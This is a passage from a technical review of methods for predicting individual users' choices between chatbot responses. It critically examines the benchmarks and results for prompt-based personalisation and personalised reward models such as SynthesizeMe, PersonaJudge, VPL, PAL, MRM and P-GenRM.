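A fair test would have every model predict the same people's unpublished choices between the same pairs of responses. AttuneBench comes close, because Lubrano and colleagues collected the conversations up to March 2026 and hadn't released them in full before testing the models. But it has eleven participants, and only one of them judged each reply, so it can't show whether a model predicts shared preferences or individual ones.

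Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose 75 of 100 choices match the consensus and 25 are deviation items, and a non-personal model picks the consensus response on 70% of both kinds. It gets 60 choices right. A stronger model that picks the consensus response 90% of the time gets 70 right, but its accuracy on deviation items, where people disagree with the majority, falls from 30% to 10%. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) shows that modeling shared preferences better can raise accuracy. A more flexible statistical model, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Adding people's stated priorities to that model changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

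Several people would therefore need to judge each pair, as in the part of Community Alignment where at least ten people judged each prompt. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for consensus and deviation items, with and without giving the model each person's past choices. They should also separate pairs that differ in correctness from those that differ only in taste.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 which response "better answers the user's query". The prompt should instead ask the models to predict the person's choice.

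The test would also need many more models. If eleven models gave a correlation of 0.5 between capability and accuracy, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.85. With 30 models it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7, which would exclude zero. Both intervals assume the models are independent, and several sizes of one model family provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

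## What does a model gain from being shown a person's past choices?

The simplest way to personalise a prediction is to put information about the person in the prompt. This needs no training, so it works even with models that outsiders can't modify. Researchers have tried several kinds of information. The examples below are for Omar, who usually picks the shorter response.

| Information | What the prompt might contain about Omar |
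|---|---|
| Demographic details | He is 41, lives in Leeds and works as an electrician. |
| Remembered facts | He is learning to cook. He owns a white cotton shirt. |
| Past choices | The wine stain question, both responses and the fact that he picked the short one |
| Written persona | He wants practical answers he can use at once and has little patience for background. |
| His own explanations | "The shirt was already in the sink. I just needed to know whether to use cold water." |

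Past choices take up the most space in the prompt. *EpiPersona* (2026) uses a typical layout, showing each past choice as a conversation, two responses and the word "First" or "Second" to mark the user's choice. The model then has to predict which of two new responses the user will prefer. A persona is much shorter, but a language model usually has to write it from the past choices, and it can misread them. For example, it may conclude that a user prefers short answers when he picked some only because the long ones contained mistakes.

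### How SynthesizeMe builds a prompt

SynthesizeMe guards against this by testing its explanations. As before, ten of Omar's twenty pairs are for evidence, four are for checking ideas and six are for the final test.

The model begins with the ten evidence pairs and no information about Omar. For each pair, it reasons about which response he might prefer, then predicts one. On the wine stain question, it suggests that someone with a fresh stain wants to act quickly, and predicts the short answer. Omar chose that one, so SynthesizeMe keeps the reasoning. On the laptop question, it suggests that a buyer wants a full comparison, and predicts the detailed answer. Omar chose the short one, so SynthesizeMe discards that reasoning.

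Suppose the model gets six of the ten right. SynthesizeMe puts those six choices, with the reasoning for each, into a prompt, and the model uses them to predict the four checking pairs. SynthesizeMe repeats this ten times with different random selections of evidence and keeps the attempt that predicts those four most accurately.

Next, the model writes a persona from the reasoning that survived. It might write that Omar wants practical answers he can use at once. The instructions for writing personas matter too, so Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to rewrite them and pick example personas that helped predict the choices of PRISM users outside the test group. The same instructions also worked on Arena.

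Finally, SynthesizeMe goes through the ten evidence pairs again with the persona in the prompt. The model now gets the laptop question right, so that pair can serve as an example too. After another ten attempts, SynthesizeMe keeps the set of examples that best helps the model predict the four checking pairs. The model then predicts Omar's last six choices using a prompt that contains the persona and these examples.

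Discarding wrong predictions removes useful examples, because the choices that a model predicts wrongly without information about Omar reveal the most about his taste. The second pass can recover some of these choices, and the prompt can also include up to four choices without any reasoning.

The check is also weak for people with few choices. A typical Arena user has seven pairs, with only one or two for checking, and a guess is right on any one pair half the time. Even with four checking pairs, ten independent attempts at guessing would have a 48% chance of getting all four right at least once.

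### What the added information was worth

Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe with simpler prompts. One used the demographic details PRISM participants had supplied. Another imitated ChatGPT's memory feature by having a model note one to five facts about the user from each earlier interaction. These are the accuracies of three Llama models on PRISM.

| Added to the prompt | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
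| Nothing | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Remembered facts | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 51.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| The same, using persona instructions optimised with the 70B model | 52.1% | 55.2% | – |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices help more than demographic details. This is clearly right for the 70B model, since only the prompts with past choices improved its accuracy. But the 8B model's best score with past choices is only 1.2 points above its score with demographic details, and the 3B model did best with demographic details, by more than the margin of error. The 3B model may handle prompts that contain several whole conversations poorly. The demographic prompt also came from another study, and its different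 wording may have suited the 3B model better.

On Arena, which has no demographic details, the 8B model's score rose from 53.7% to 61.6% when it was given a persona and past choices and used the persona instructions from the 70B model. A small model can therefore gain a lot from past choices if a larger one helps prepare the prompt, although these scores have margins of error of about 4 points.

The personas may have added little because so many of them were generic. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the Arena personas by theme, the most common themes were analytical depth, structured information, curiosity, and accuracy and precision. Most people like accurate, well-organised answers, so a persona that includes these qualities doesn't help much to distinguish one user from another. A liking for humour would be more distinctive, but only eight personas fell under that theme.

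Gains were smaller in other model families, with SynthesizeMe adding an average of 1.0 points on Arena and 1.3 on PRISM across seven Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 14 comparisons, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena. Ryan and colleagues ran only the Qwen models more than once, and the gain was statistically significant in three of the six Qwen comparisons.

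Even the 70B model scored only 57.8% on PRISM, well below the 64% of the non-personal reward model trained on PRISM ratings. Part of the prompted model's gain from seeing a person's past choices may therefore come from learning what PRISM participants generally like. Showing the model another participant's choices instead would reveal how much, but none of these comparisons did that.

### How much history helps

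On Arena, the 70B model's accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional past choice, and five were enough for it to beat the same model without personal information. Ryan and colleagues tested from 2 to 15 choices, so the whole range would add about ten points. But at each step they included only users who had at least that many past choices. The scores for 15 choices therefore come from a few very active users, whose preferences may be easier to predict for other reasons. Testing the same users with 2, 5 and then 15 choices would avoid this problem.

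In a simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, a statistical model that learned from 40 choices achieved 58% of the benefit of knowing a user's tastes exactly. The simulated users had fixed tastes and made choices that fit the model's assumptions, so real people's tastes would probably be harder to learn.

More text about a person can also make predictions worse. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM and found that two methods of summarising a user's full history did worse than using no personal information. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found that, for predicting Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour, five of a user's comments on similar matters worked better than demographic details, while many or all of the user's posts did worse. *Demographic Prompting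 at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more demographic attributes can reduce a model's agreement with human annotators. The last two studies are about labels, not choices between responses, but all three support using a few relevant pieces of evidence rather than a complete record.

Concrete evidence also seems more useful than abstract statements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared what PRISM participants said mattered to them, such as factuality or creativity, with how they rated responses. Their stated priorities were related to which models they liked, but had almost no relation to how much they rewarded length. Their written feedback was more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Explicit requests about length were uncommon, however. A text search found that 7% of participants had asked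 for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones.

In that study, personal information of any kind improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 points. Llama 70B gained 3.4 points on PRISM, but from a different starting point. The statistical model already accounted for what participants liked in general, so personal information could help only by showing how they differed from one another. The model also had a median of six conversations per person to learn from, too few to estimate most people's tastes well.

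*P-GenRM* reports more favorable results for stated preferences. In a preliminary test, a persona inferred from past choices improved predictions, and adding the user's explicit criteria improved them further.

### PersonaJudge and the value of explanations

PersonaJudge, from He and colleagues, is the most careful test of what past choices add to a prompt, because it compares adding a person's own choices with adding somebody else's. Its 32 annotators judged response pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset for harmlessness, helpfulness or both. Ten did both tasks, so each task had 21 annotators. Each person made 100 judgements per task, 4,200 in all, and could answer "neutral" instead of picking a response.

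While the annotators worked, the software recorded their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Afterwards, they watched a replay of each judgement and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the responses and decided.

Each annotator made 100 judgements, of which 40 were available as prompt examples and 60 were used for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier each received one, two, four or eight examples. The examples contained either the judgement alone or the judgement with the interface log, the spoken explanation or both, which made 64 settings in total. In every setting, the model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, which response they would prefer.

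The table averages over the four models and the different numbers of examples. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Evidence in each example | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgement only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgement and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgement and explanation | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Explanations helped most, though the improvement over judgements alone was statistically significant only on helpfulness, not on harmlessness. Interface logs lowered accuracy on both tasks, and the drop was statistically significant on harmlessness. The models received the logs as long lists of events with screen coordinates and times, from which anyone would probably struggle to work out a preference. A short summary, such as which response the annotator reread, might be more useful.

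Annotators took just under a minute to make a judgement and another five to explain it, so they could make about six unexplained judgements in the time it took to make and explain one. But accuracy stopped rising noticeably after four examples, so at that point an explanation is probably a better use of an annotator's time than another judgement.

The best setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, scored 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points more than the same model without examples, and 55.8% on helpfulness, a gain of 5.8 points. He and colleagues picked this setting out of 64 using the same judgements they used to measure its accuracy, so a new test would probably find smaller gains. After they corrected for testing so many settings, only three differences on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant. The 9.9-point gain can't be one of the three, because its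 p-value was 0.046 even before the correction.

### Whose examples were they?

Showing the model an annotator's own examples instead of another annotator's improved its predictions by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Both differences are statistically significant. Predictions improved for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 on helpfulness.

| Number of examples | Harmlessness, own | Harmlessness, another's | Helpfulness, own | Helpfulness, another's |
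|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

He and colleagues say that the advantage is absent with one example and grows as the model sees more, as you would expect if the model were learning about the person. This is true of harmlessness, but on helpfulness the advantage is already 4.0 points with one example and hardly changes. Part of the helpfulness advantage may come from two annotators who rarely answered "neutral". The researchers skipped the question about whether these two had a preference, which gave the predictions some personal information that wasn't in the examples.

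Some of the advantage also comes from another annotator's examples lowering the models' scores. On helpfulness, models averaged 51.5% with the annotator's own examples, 47.1% with another annotator's, and 49.6% with no examples, though the last figure comes from a slightly larger set. So about 1.9 of the 4.4 points are an improvement over having no examples. On harmlessness, another annotator's examples made almost no difference, so nearly all of the 2.8 points are an improvement over having no examples.

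That improvement was very uneven. Without examples, the four models' average accuracy was 12% and 21% on the two harmlessness annotators they predicted worst. With examples, it rose to 53% and 44%. The whole average gain on harmlessness came from these two of the 21 annotators. For one annotator whom the models predicted well without examples, accuracy fell from about 63% to 52%.

The neutral answer probably explains this. Models without examples almost never predicted it, so they did badly on anyone who chose it most of the time. Examples raised the share of neutral predictions to between 10% and 20%, which helped with those people but added mistakes for annotators who usually had a preference. Much of what the models learned may therefore have been that some people often answer "neutral", which is real personal information but is little help in predicting which response they like.

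### Why 36% on deviation items isn't enough

When an annotator's answer differed from the consensus, PersonaJudge predicted that exact answer 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Predicting the consensus would always be wrong on these items. Compared with a rule that always predicts each annotator's most frequent answer, PersonaJudge was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

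Both results can be true because only about 20 of every 100 harmlessness judgements are deviation items. PersonaJudge gets 7 of those right and about 42 of the other 80, for a total of 49. The consensus gets none of the deviation items right and all of the other 80. PersonaJudge does predict some disagreements, but it makes so many mistakes on the other items that it does no better overall than always predicting the annotator's most frequent answer, which gets about 50 right and doesn't require reading the responses.

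The researchers' choice of examples also put the models at a disadvantage against this rule. When a model had to predict whether an annotator would have a preference, half of its examples were neutral and half were not, whatever the annotator's habits. Someone who answered "neutral" nine times out of ten would look evenly divided. This balancing removes the information the rule uses. Adding a sentence to the prompt with each annotator's share of neutral answers would restore it.

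Guessing at random among three answers would get 33% of deviation items right, so 36% is less impressive than the comparison with zero suggests. He et al. also found that PersonaJudge departed from the consensus more often when the annotator did, by 11.7 percentage points on harmlessness and 14.7 on helpfulness. When it departed on a deviation item, it gave the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

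A model that knew nothing about the annotators could also do well on these measures. On every deviation item, the pair's three annotators split two to one. The remaining items include all the pairs on which everyone agreed, which are usually clearer, so any reasonable judge would depart from the consensus more often on the split pairs. The comparison with another annotator's examples is much better evidence of personalisation, because it uses the same pairs and changes only whose examples the model saw.

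### Who is hard to predict

The models' accuracy, averaged over all 64 settings, ranged from 38% to 57% across the harmlessness annotators and from 39% to 66% across the helpfulness annotators. On helpfulness, people who often answered "neutral" were much harder to predict. The correlation between an annotator's share of neutral answers and the models' accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness.

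People who often disagreed with the other annotators were harder to predict on both tasks, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.68. This is a problem for personalisation because a non-personal predictor works worst for these people, so personal information ought to help most with them.

Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often answered "neutral" on one also tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. How easy an annotator was to predict on one task was only weakly correlated with how easy they were to predict on the other, at 0.18. With only ten people, the true value of that second correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive.

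### Turning choices into written rules

SenseJudge, from Li and colleagues, replaces past choices with short statements of preference. DeepSeek-R1 reads a pair of responses and the annotator's choice, then writes a possible reason for that choice. For Omar's wine stain choice, it might write that he prefers instructions without background. A judge model then uses each statement in turn to predict all the choices in the sample. SenseJudge searches for the set of statements whose predictions, combined by majority vote, best match the annotator's choices, and uses that set to predict choices on new pairs.

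Ten statements can form 1,023 different sets, so one set may fit the sample well by luck. SynthesizeMe reduces this risk by checking its hypotheses on separate choices. SenseJudge uses the same choices to write and select the statements, but its results on new pairs were still good.

| Judge | Without statements | With SenseJudge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.0% | 70.7% | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% | 67.9% | 7.6 |
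| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.9% | 71.2% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9% | 72.8% | 5.9 |

These gains are larger and more consistent than those of SynthesizeMe or PersonaJudge, but they may not come mainly from learning individual preferences. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15.5 points on programming and 13.9 on logic, where people should mostly agree, but only 6.4 on creative writing and 5.3 on role-play. Qwen3-14B's results fit personalisation better, with no gain on maths and 12.3 points on creative writing, though its largest gain was 22.9 points on translation.

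Taking a majority vote over several answers would raise accuracy even if the statements contained nothing about the annotator. It would also outvote the occasional answer that lacks the exact phrase Li and colleagues' scoring requires. The method also does well when there is no individual to learn about. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, it scored 90.6% on RewardBench, a general test of response quality, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4o.

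All three SenseJudge annotators judged the same pairs, so Li and colleagues could score the predictions made for one annotator against another's choices. If accuracy hardly fell, the statements would mostly describe what makes a response good in general.

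## What do reward models trained to represent individuals add?

A model given someone's past choices in a prompt has to interpret them using what it has already learned about people. Researchers can instead train a reward model on many people's choices, so that it learns the main ways their tastes differ. A few choices from a new person may then be enough to estimate that person's taste.

In the simplest version, the score of a response is

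r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and f(x, y) is a short list of features of the response. The weights w_u measure how much person u likes each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A neural network learns one set of features for everyone from all the choices in the training data. Only the weights differ between people, and there may be as few as two per person.

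### How three choices can reverse a prediction

Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the model first gives Omar the population's weights, 0.5 for each. He asks for help with poor sleep. Response A scores 2 points higher on detail, and response B scores 1 point higher on warmth. A's lead is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% chance that Omar prefers A.

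The model then learns from three of Omar's past choices. In each of them he picked the shorter response.

| Past choice | Detail, chosen minus rejected | Warmth, chosen minus rejected | Probability the model gave his choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | −2 | 0 | 27% |
| Choosing a laptop | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Explaining inflation | −1 | 0 | 38% |

One training step changes the weights by

step size × (1 − p) × (f(chosen) − f(rejected))

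summed over the three choices, where p is the probability in the last column. Surprising choices therefore count for more. With a step size of 0.4, Omar's weight for detail falls from 0.5 to −0.53, and his weight for warmth rises to 0.7. A now trails B by 1.77, and its chance drops from 62% to 15%.

The weight for warmth rose only because the short laptop answer also happened to be warmer. Omar may not care about warmth at all, so preference attribution is still a problem. In a real model, the problem is also harder to notice because the learned features don't have names like "detail".

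Omar's negative weight matters too, because a model with one feature and no negative weights has to rank responses the same way for everyone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With a single feature, LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, scored 51%, while the paper's own method, which allows them, scored 89%. LoRe caught up when it had two features, since one can then be the reverse of the other.

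### Four ways to describe a person

| Design | What represents the person | How a new person's representation is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | A list of numbers, called a latent vector | A trained network computes it from their past choices |
| PAL | A mixture of a few prototype preferences | Training finds the mixture that best fits their past choices |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | The past choices themselves | The model reads them alongside the new pair |
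| Reward factorisation | A weight for each learned scoring function | Training fits the weights to their answers to selected questions |

In VPL, a language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A smaller network takes the embeddings from several of a person's past choices and produces a latent vector, along with an estimate of how uncertain that vector is. The reward model then uses this vector to score each new response. VPL needs no further training for a new person, because the network can compute their vector from their past choices.

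PAL learns a few prototypes, each representing one kind of taste, and describes each person as a mix of them. Omar might be 80% one prototype and 20% another. Ryan and colleagues' version had two prototypes, so it describes each person with a single number. This needs little data, but it can represent people only as mixes of the same two tastes.

GPO uses a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict which response a person will pick. The transformer takes the person's embedded past choices and the new pair as input, without a separate description of the person. The order of the past choices doesn't affect the prediction. GPO was built to predict how groups answer survey questions, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to individual preference pairs.

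Reward factorisation is closest to the formula above. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes a version that learns the features, or base functions, from a table with a row for each person and a column for each response pair. The method relies on patterns in who chose what, so several people must judge the same pairs. PRISM lacks this overlap, so the researchers used language models to supply 50 simulated preferences per prompt, which means their PRISM results are largely about simulated people.

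This method also selects the questions that a new person answers. It looks for the pair of responses, A and B, with the largest value of

U(A, B) = max |(w − ŵ) · (f(A) − f(B))|

where ŵ is the current estimate of the person's weights and the maximum is over all the weights w that are still plausible. After Omar's three choices, the model has more evidence about detail than about warmth. A useful next question would offer him two equally detailed responses, one warm and one cool. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

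The researchers also compared three of the designs on simulated users who each had two traits, such as liking long or formal answers. After 20 answers from a new user, reward factorisation scored 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the text describes them as a measure of prediction but the table's caption calls them win rates.

In a small study, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices and then compared 15 personalised replies with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but the study didn't compare these replies with ones tailored to another volunteer, so some of the changes may have made the replies better for most people.

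### An ordinary reward model did better

Ryan and colleagues compared three of these designs with an ordinary reward model on PersonalRewardBench. The ordinary model is the Llama model from the comparison of sizes that was trained on everyone's pooled choices.

| Model | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
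| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | – | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | – | 56.8% | 54.2% | – |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |

The pooled model scores 3 to 13 points higher than the best personalised model in every column. Ryan and colleagues lacked the hardware to run VPL and PAL at 70B. *P-GenRM*, which introduces a newer personalised model, later reported results for both at that size, using a slightly different Llama model. Both methods scored between 57% and 60% on each dataset, compared with 71.1% and 63.4% for the pooled model.

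These results show how much a predictor can gain from learning what a particular population likes. The pooled model also doesn't need to have seen the test users to reach its PRISM score. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled 7B Qwen model scored 64.0% on 278 PRISM participants, none of whose choices were in its training data.

But the comparison isn't a fair test of whether personal information helps, because the pooled model had far more training data. It could learn from people with only one or two recorded choices, and from pairs that the benchmark's filters had removed. It trained on 23,025 Arena entries and 43,532 PRISM entries. The benchmark's own training groups have 23 Arena users and 280 PRISM users, who supplied about 235 Arena pairs and 6,500 PRISM pairs if they had an average number each. Twenty-three people are probably too few for a model to learn how tastes vary.

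Adding personas to the pooled model gives a better comparison because the amount of training data stays the same. When Ryan and colleagues added the personas from SynthesizeMe, accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.7 points, and every change was within the margin of error.

### When every method gets the same data

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the fairer test in *One Adapts to Any*. They trained the pooled model and the personalised ones on the same people's choices, and most of the models used embeddings from the same pretrained reward model. They also introduced meta reward modelling (MRM), which learns starting weights that a single training step can adapt to a new person, much like the step in Omar's example.

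The study used PRISM data from 1,287 people and TL;DR data from 40 people, each of whom had judged thousands of pairs of summaries. Half the people in each dataset were available for training, with up to 150 pairs per person on TL;DR. The other half were new to the model, which adapted to each new person on TL;DR using 50 of their pairs.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.4% | 68.1% |
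| VPL | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| MRM with newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.7% |

The pooled model's large lead over VPL and GPO has disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from the difference in training data. VPL and GPO still don't beat the pooled model on PRISM. The best version of MRM beats it there by 0.9 points, but about half of that comes from newer embeddings that most of the other methods didn't use. With the older embeddings, MRM leads by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR. Some of MRM's lead may come from learning better shared features rather than from adapting to each person.

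Small gains are possible even when people do have distinct tastes. Let s be the share of pairs on which the personalised model's prediction differs from the pooled model's, and let p be how often the personalised model is right on those pairs. Its gain in accuracy is

s × (2p − 1)

If a reward model trained to represent individuals changes the prediction on 10% of pairs and is right on 55% of those, its accuracy rises by 1 percentage point. It has to change many predictions, or be right on nearly all the ones it changes, to gain much more.

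A personalised model might still be useful if it helped the people whom the pooled model predicts worst. Cai and colleagues designed MRM to give these people more weight in training. MRM scored 37.9% on the tenth of PRISM participants it predicted worst, compared with about 36% for a version without the learned starting weights. Scores below 50% don't show that the models had these people's tastes backwards, because a group chosen for its low scores will include people for whom the model was unlucky. If every participant had 15 test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each one, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%.

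Ma and colleagues report one result that seems to favour personalised models. On Personalized RewardBench, the personalised models GPO and VPL both averaged about 64%, while the pooled model with the same 8B Llama base averaged 59%. But the 8B pooled model is probably a weak baseline, since it did much worse than the 3B pooled model. The benchmark also has one question per user and constructed labels, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the personalised methods to fit it.

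### P-GenRM writes an evaluation before scoring

*P-GenRM*, published by a team at Alibaba in February 2026, reports the clearest gains over a pooled model on real people's choices. It uses a language model that writes out its reasoning, rather than a fixed set of weights. The model reads three of a person's past choices, describes what the person seems to want in the current situation, and lists weighted criteria, which it then uses to score both responses.

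The criteria and their weights can change with the question. When one person asked for music recommendations, the written evaluation gave helpfulness 30 of 100 points and factual accuracy 20. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, it gave accuracy 25 points and added a criterion, openness to philosophical discussion, worth 15. With a fixed w_u, the criteria could change like this only if the features took the question into account.

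Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicting the right choice and for covering the preferences that people stated or another model inferred. The last stage adds more of the difficult pairs.

P-GenRM can also write several evaluations and average their scores, which reduces the effect of one bad guess about the person. It can use other people's preferences too. The researchers sorted users into 50 groups with similar inferred preferences. For each prediction, the model finds the most similar users in the person's group and scores the responses as if each of those users were choosing. The final score combines the average of these scores with the average from the person's own evaluations.

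| Model, 8B | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 evaluations | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 16 evaluations | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 evaluations | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 evaluations and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With one evaluation, P-GenRM beats the pooled model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. The Arena test is small, so 5.5 points is only about 16 pairs. P-GenRM's best setting leads by 8.7 points on Arena and 4.8 on PRISM, but it was the best of ten settings on the same test pairs, so its lead would probably shrink a little on new ones.

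Adding data from similar users improves accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 0.3 to 0.4 points higher with 16 of a person's evaluations and data from eight similar users than with 32 of the person's own evaluations. Doubling the number of similar users to 16 lowered accuracy by more than 3 points on both datasets.

The last row is the best evidence that P-GenRM uses something specific to the person. Eight evaluations based on the person's own choices beat eight based on similar people's choices by 6.7 points on Arena and 8.1 on PRISM. These gaps probably overstate what personal information adds, because the wrong person's choices can mislead a model. On PRISM, the evaluations based on similar people's choices did worse than the pooled model, which had no personal information.

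P-GenRM may also outperform the pooled model for reasons other than personalisation, since it learned from o3's evaluations and reasons before scoring. It scored 57.1% on PRISM after the first training stage alone and 65.3% after the later stages, which reward correct predictions of other people's choices. Those later stages could have taught it what PRISM participants generally like, just as pooled training does. Training the same model without any past choices would show how much of its accuracy depends on personal information.

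Some evidence suggests that P-GenRM serves unusual users better. When each of the 50 groups on PRISM counts equally, a pooled 70B model's accuracy falls from 63.4% to 60.6%, while P-GenRM's barely changes, at 65.2%. The pooled model seems to do worse on the smaller groups, as you would expect if it mainly learned the preferences of the larger ones.

The effect of adding past choices is harder to explain. P-GenRM scored 59.8% on Arena with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The third choice seems to add 8 points and the fourth nothing. With one or two choices, P-GenRM did worse than a pooled model given no past choices. A more gradual improvement would be stronger evidence that P-GenRM was learning about each person.

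### Do longer histories help?

These tests may include too few choices per person to show what personalised models can do. Ryan and colleagues point out that most people in their benchmark have fewer than 25 pairs, while a company could learn from hundreds of conversations with the same user. Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because more of the personalised methods beat the pooled model on TL;DR than on PRISM. But the gains on TL;DR were below 2 points, and they concern summaries rather than chatbot replies.

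In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues published a test with longer histories of choices between chatbot replies. They took 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each, from about 75 choices among four responses. They used 60% of each person's conversation turns for training and the rest for validation and testing.

Their method splits each person's weights into two parts:

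w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how far person u departs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero turns the personalised model into a pooled one without changing anything else. Comparing these two versions isolates the value of the personal part better than comparing separately trained models.

The personal part added nothing measurable. The full model scored about 67%, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it started from, but removing every δ_u changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. There was also no gain among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, among the 37 with at least 250, or when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps δ_u small.

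They then tried adapting the model to 60 people it hadn't trained on.

| Pairs from the new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never improved predictions, and may have made them slightly worse with 5 or 10 pairs. A few choices can easily look like a pattern when there isn't one, as with Omar's apparent taste for warmth.

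A method that couldn't detect personal taste would produce the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on data where they already knew people's tastes. With simulated users, predictions based on a user's own weights were about 40 points more accurate than those based on another user's. The researchers also planted a preference in the PRISM data, so that one group liked a feature and another disliked it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per person.

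The method can therefore find strong, consistent differences between people, and it found none in the real choices. This is more surprising for Community Alignment than for most datasets, because its designers chose responses that would bring out differences in values. But the planted preference was strong, so the method could have missed weaker ones. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to judge general quality, and may poorly represent the features on which people differ. The method also gives each person one fixed set of weights, so it could miss the preferences of someone who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about history.

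Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the published code for LoRe, which formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen responses as ordinary text. A model could identify the chosen response from the formatting. Fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, so its originally reported scores aren't evidence that personalisation works.

P-GenRM writes new criteria for each question, so it might find preferences that fixed weights miss. Its published tests used at most four past choices per person. Community Alignment has enough choices per person to test P-GenRM with fifty of a person's own choices and, for comparison, with fifty of someone else's.

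## How does predicting a choice between replies differ from predicting a choice between whole conversations?

A reward model scores one reply at a time, but people often judge a chatbot by a whole conversation. Suppose Omar asks two chatbots about a wine stain on his shirt. One tells him to soak the shirt in cold water, and he asks whether that works on a tablecloth too. The other gives him six steps, and he writes, "Just tell me hot or cold." From then on the chatbots are answering different messages, and at the end Omar makes a single choice between the two conversations.

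That vote doesn't show which replies decided it, so it is harder to learn from. But the transcript also contains Omar's own messages, which can reveal his choice, since someone who has to repeat a question is probably not enjoying the conversation. A predictor that reads the whole transcript could therefore score higher than a per-reply predictor without being any better at judging replies. This advantage doesn't help a service that has to pick a reply before the user reacts to it.

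Early replies also change later ones. *PRISM-X*, which brought PRISM participants back two years later, used GPT-5.4 to rate every message for sycophancy. When a model was more flattering than usual, the participant's next message tended to be slightly more flattering too. The link from the participant's message to the model's next reply was more than twice as strong. These are correlations, and a change of subject could have affected both messages.

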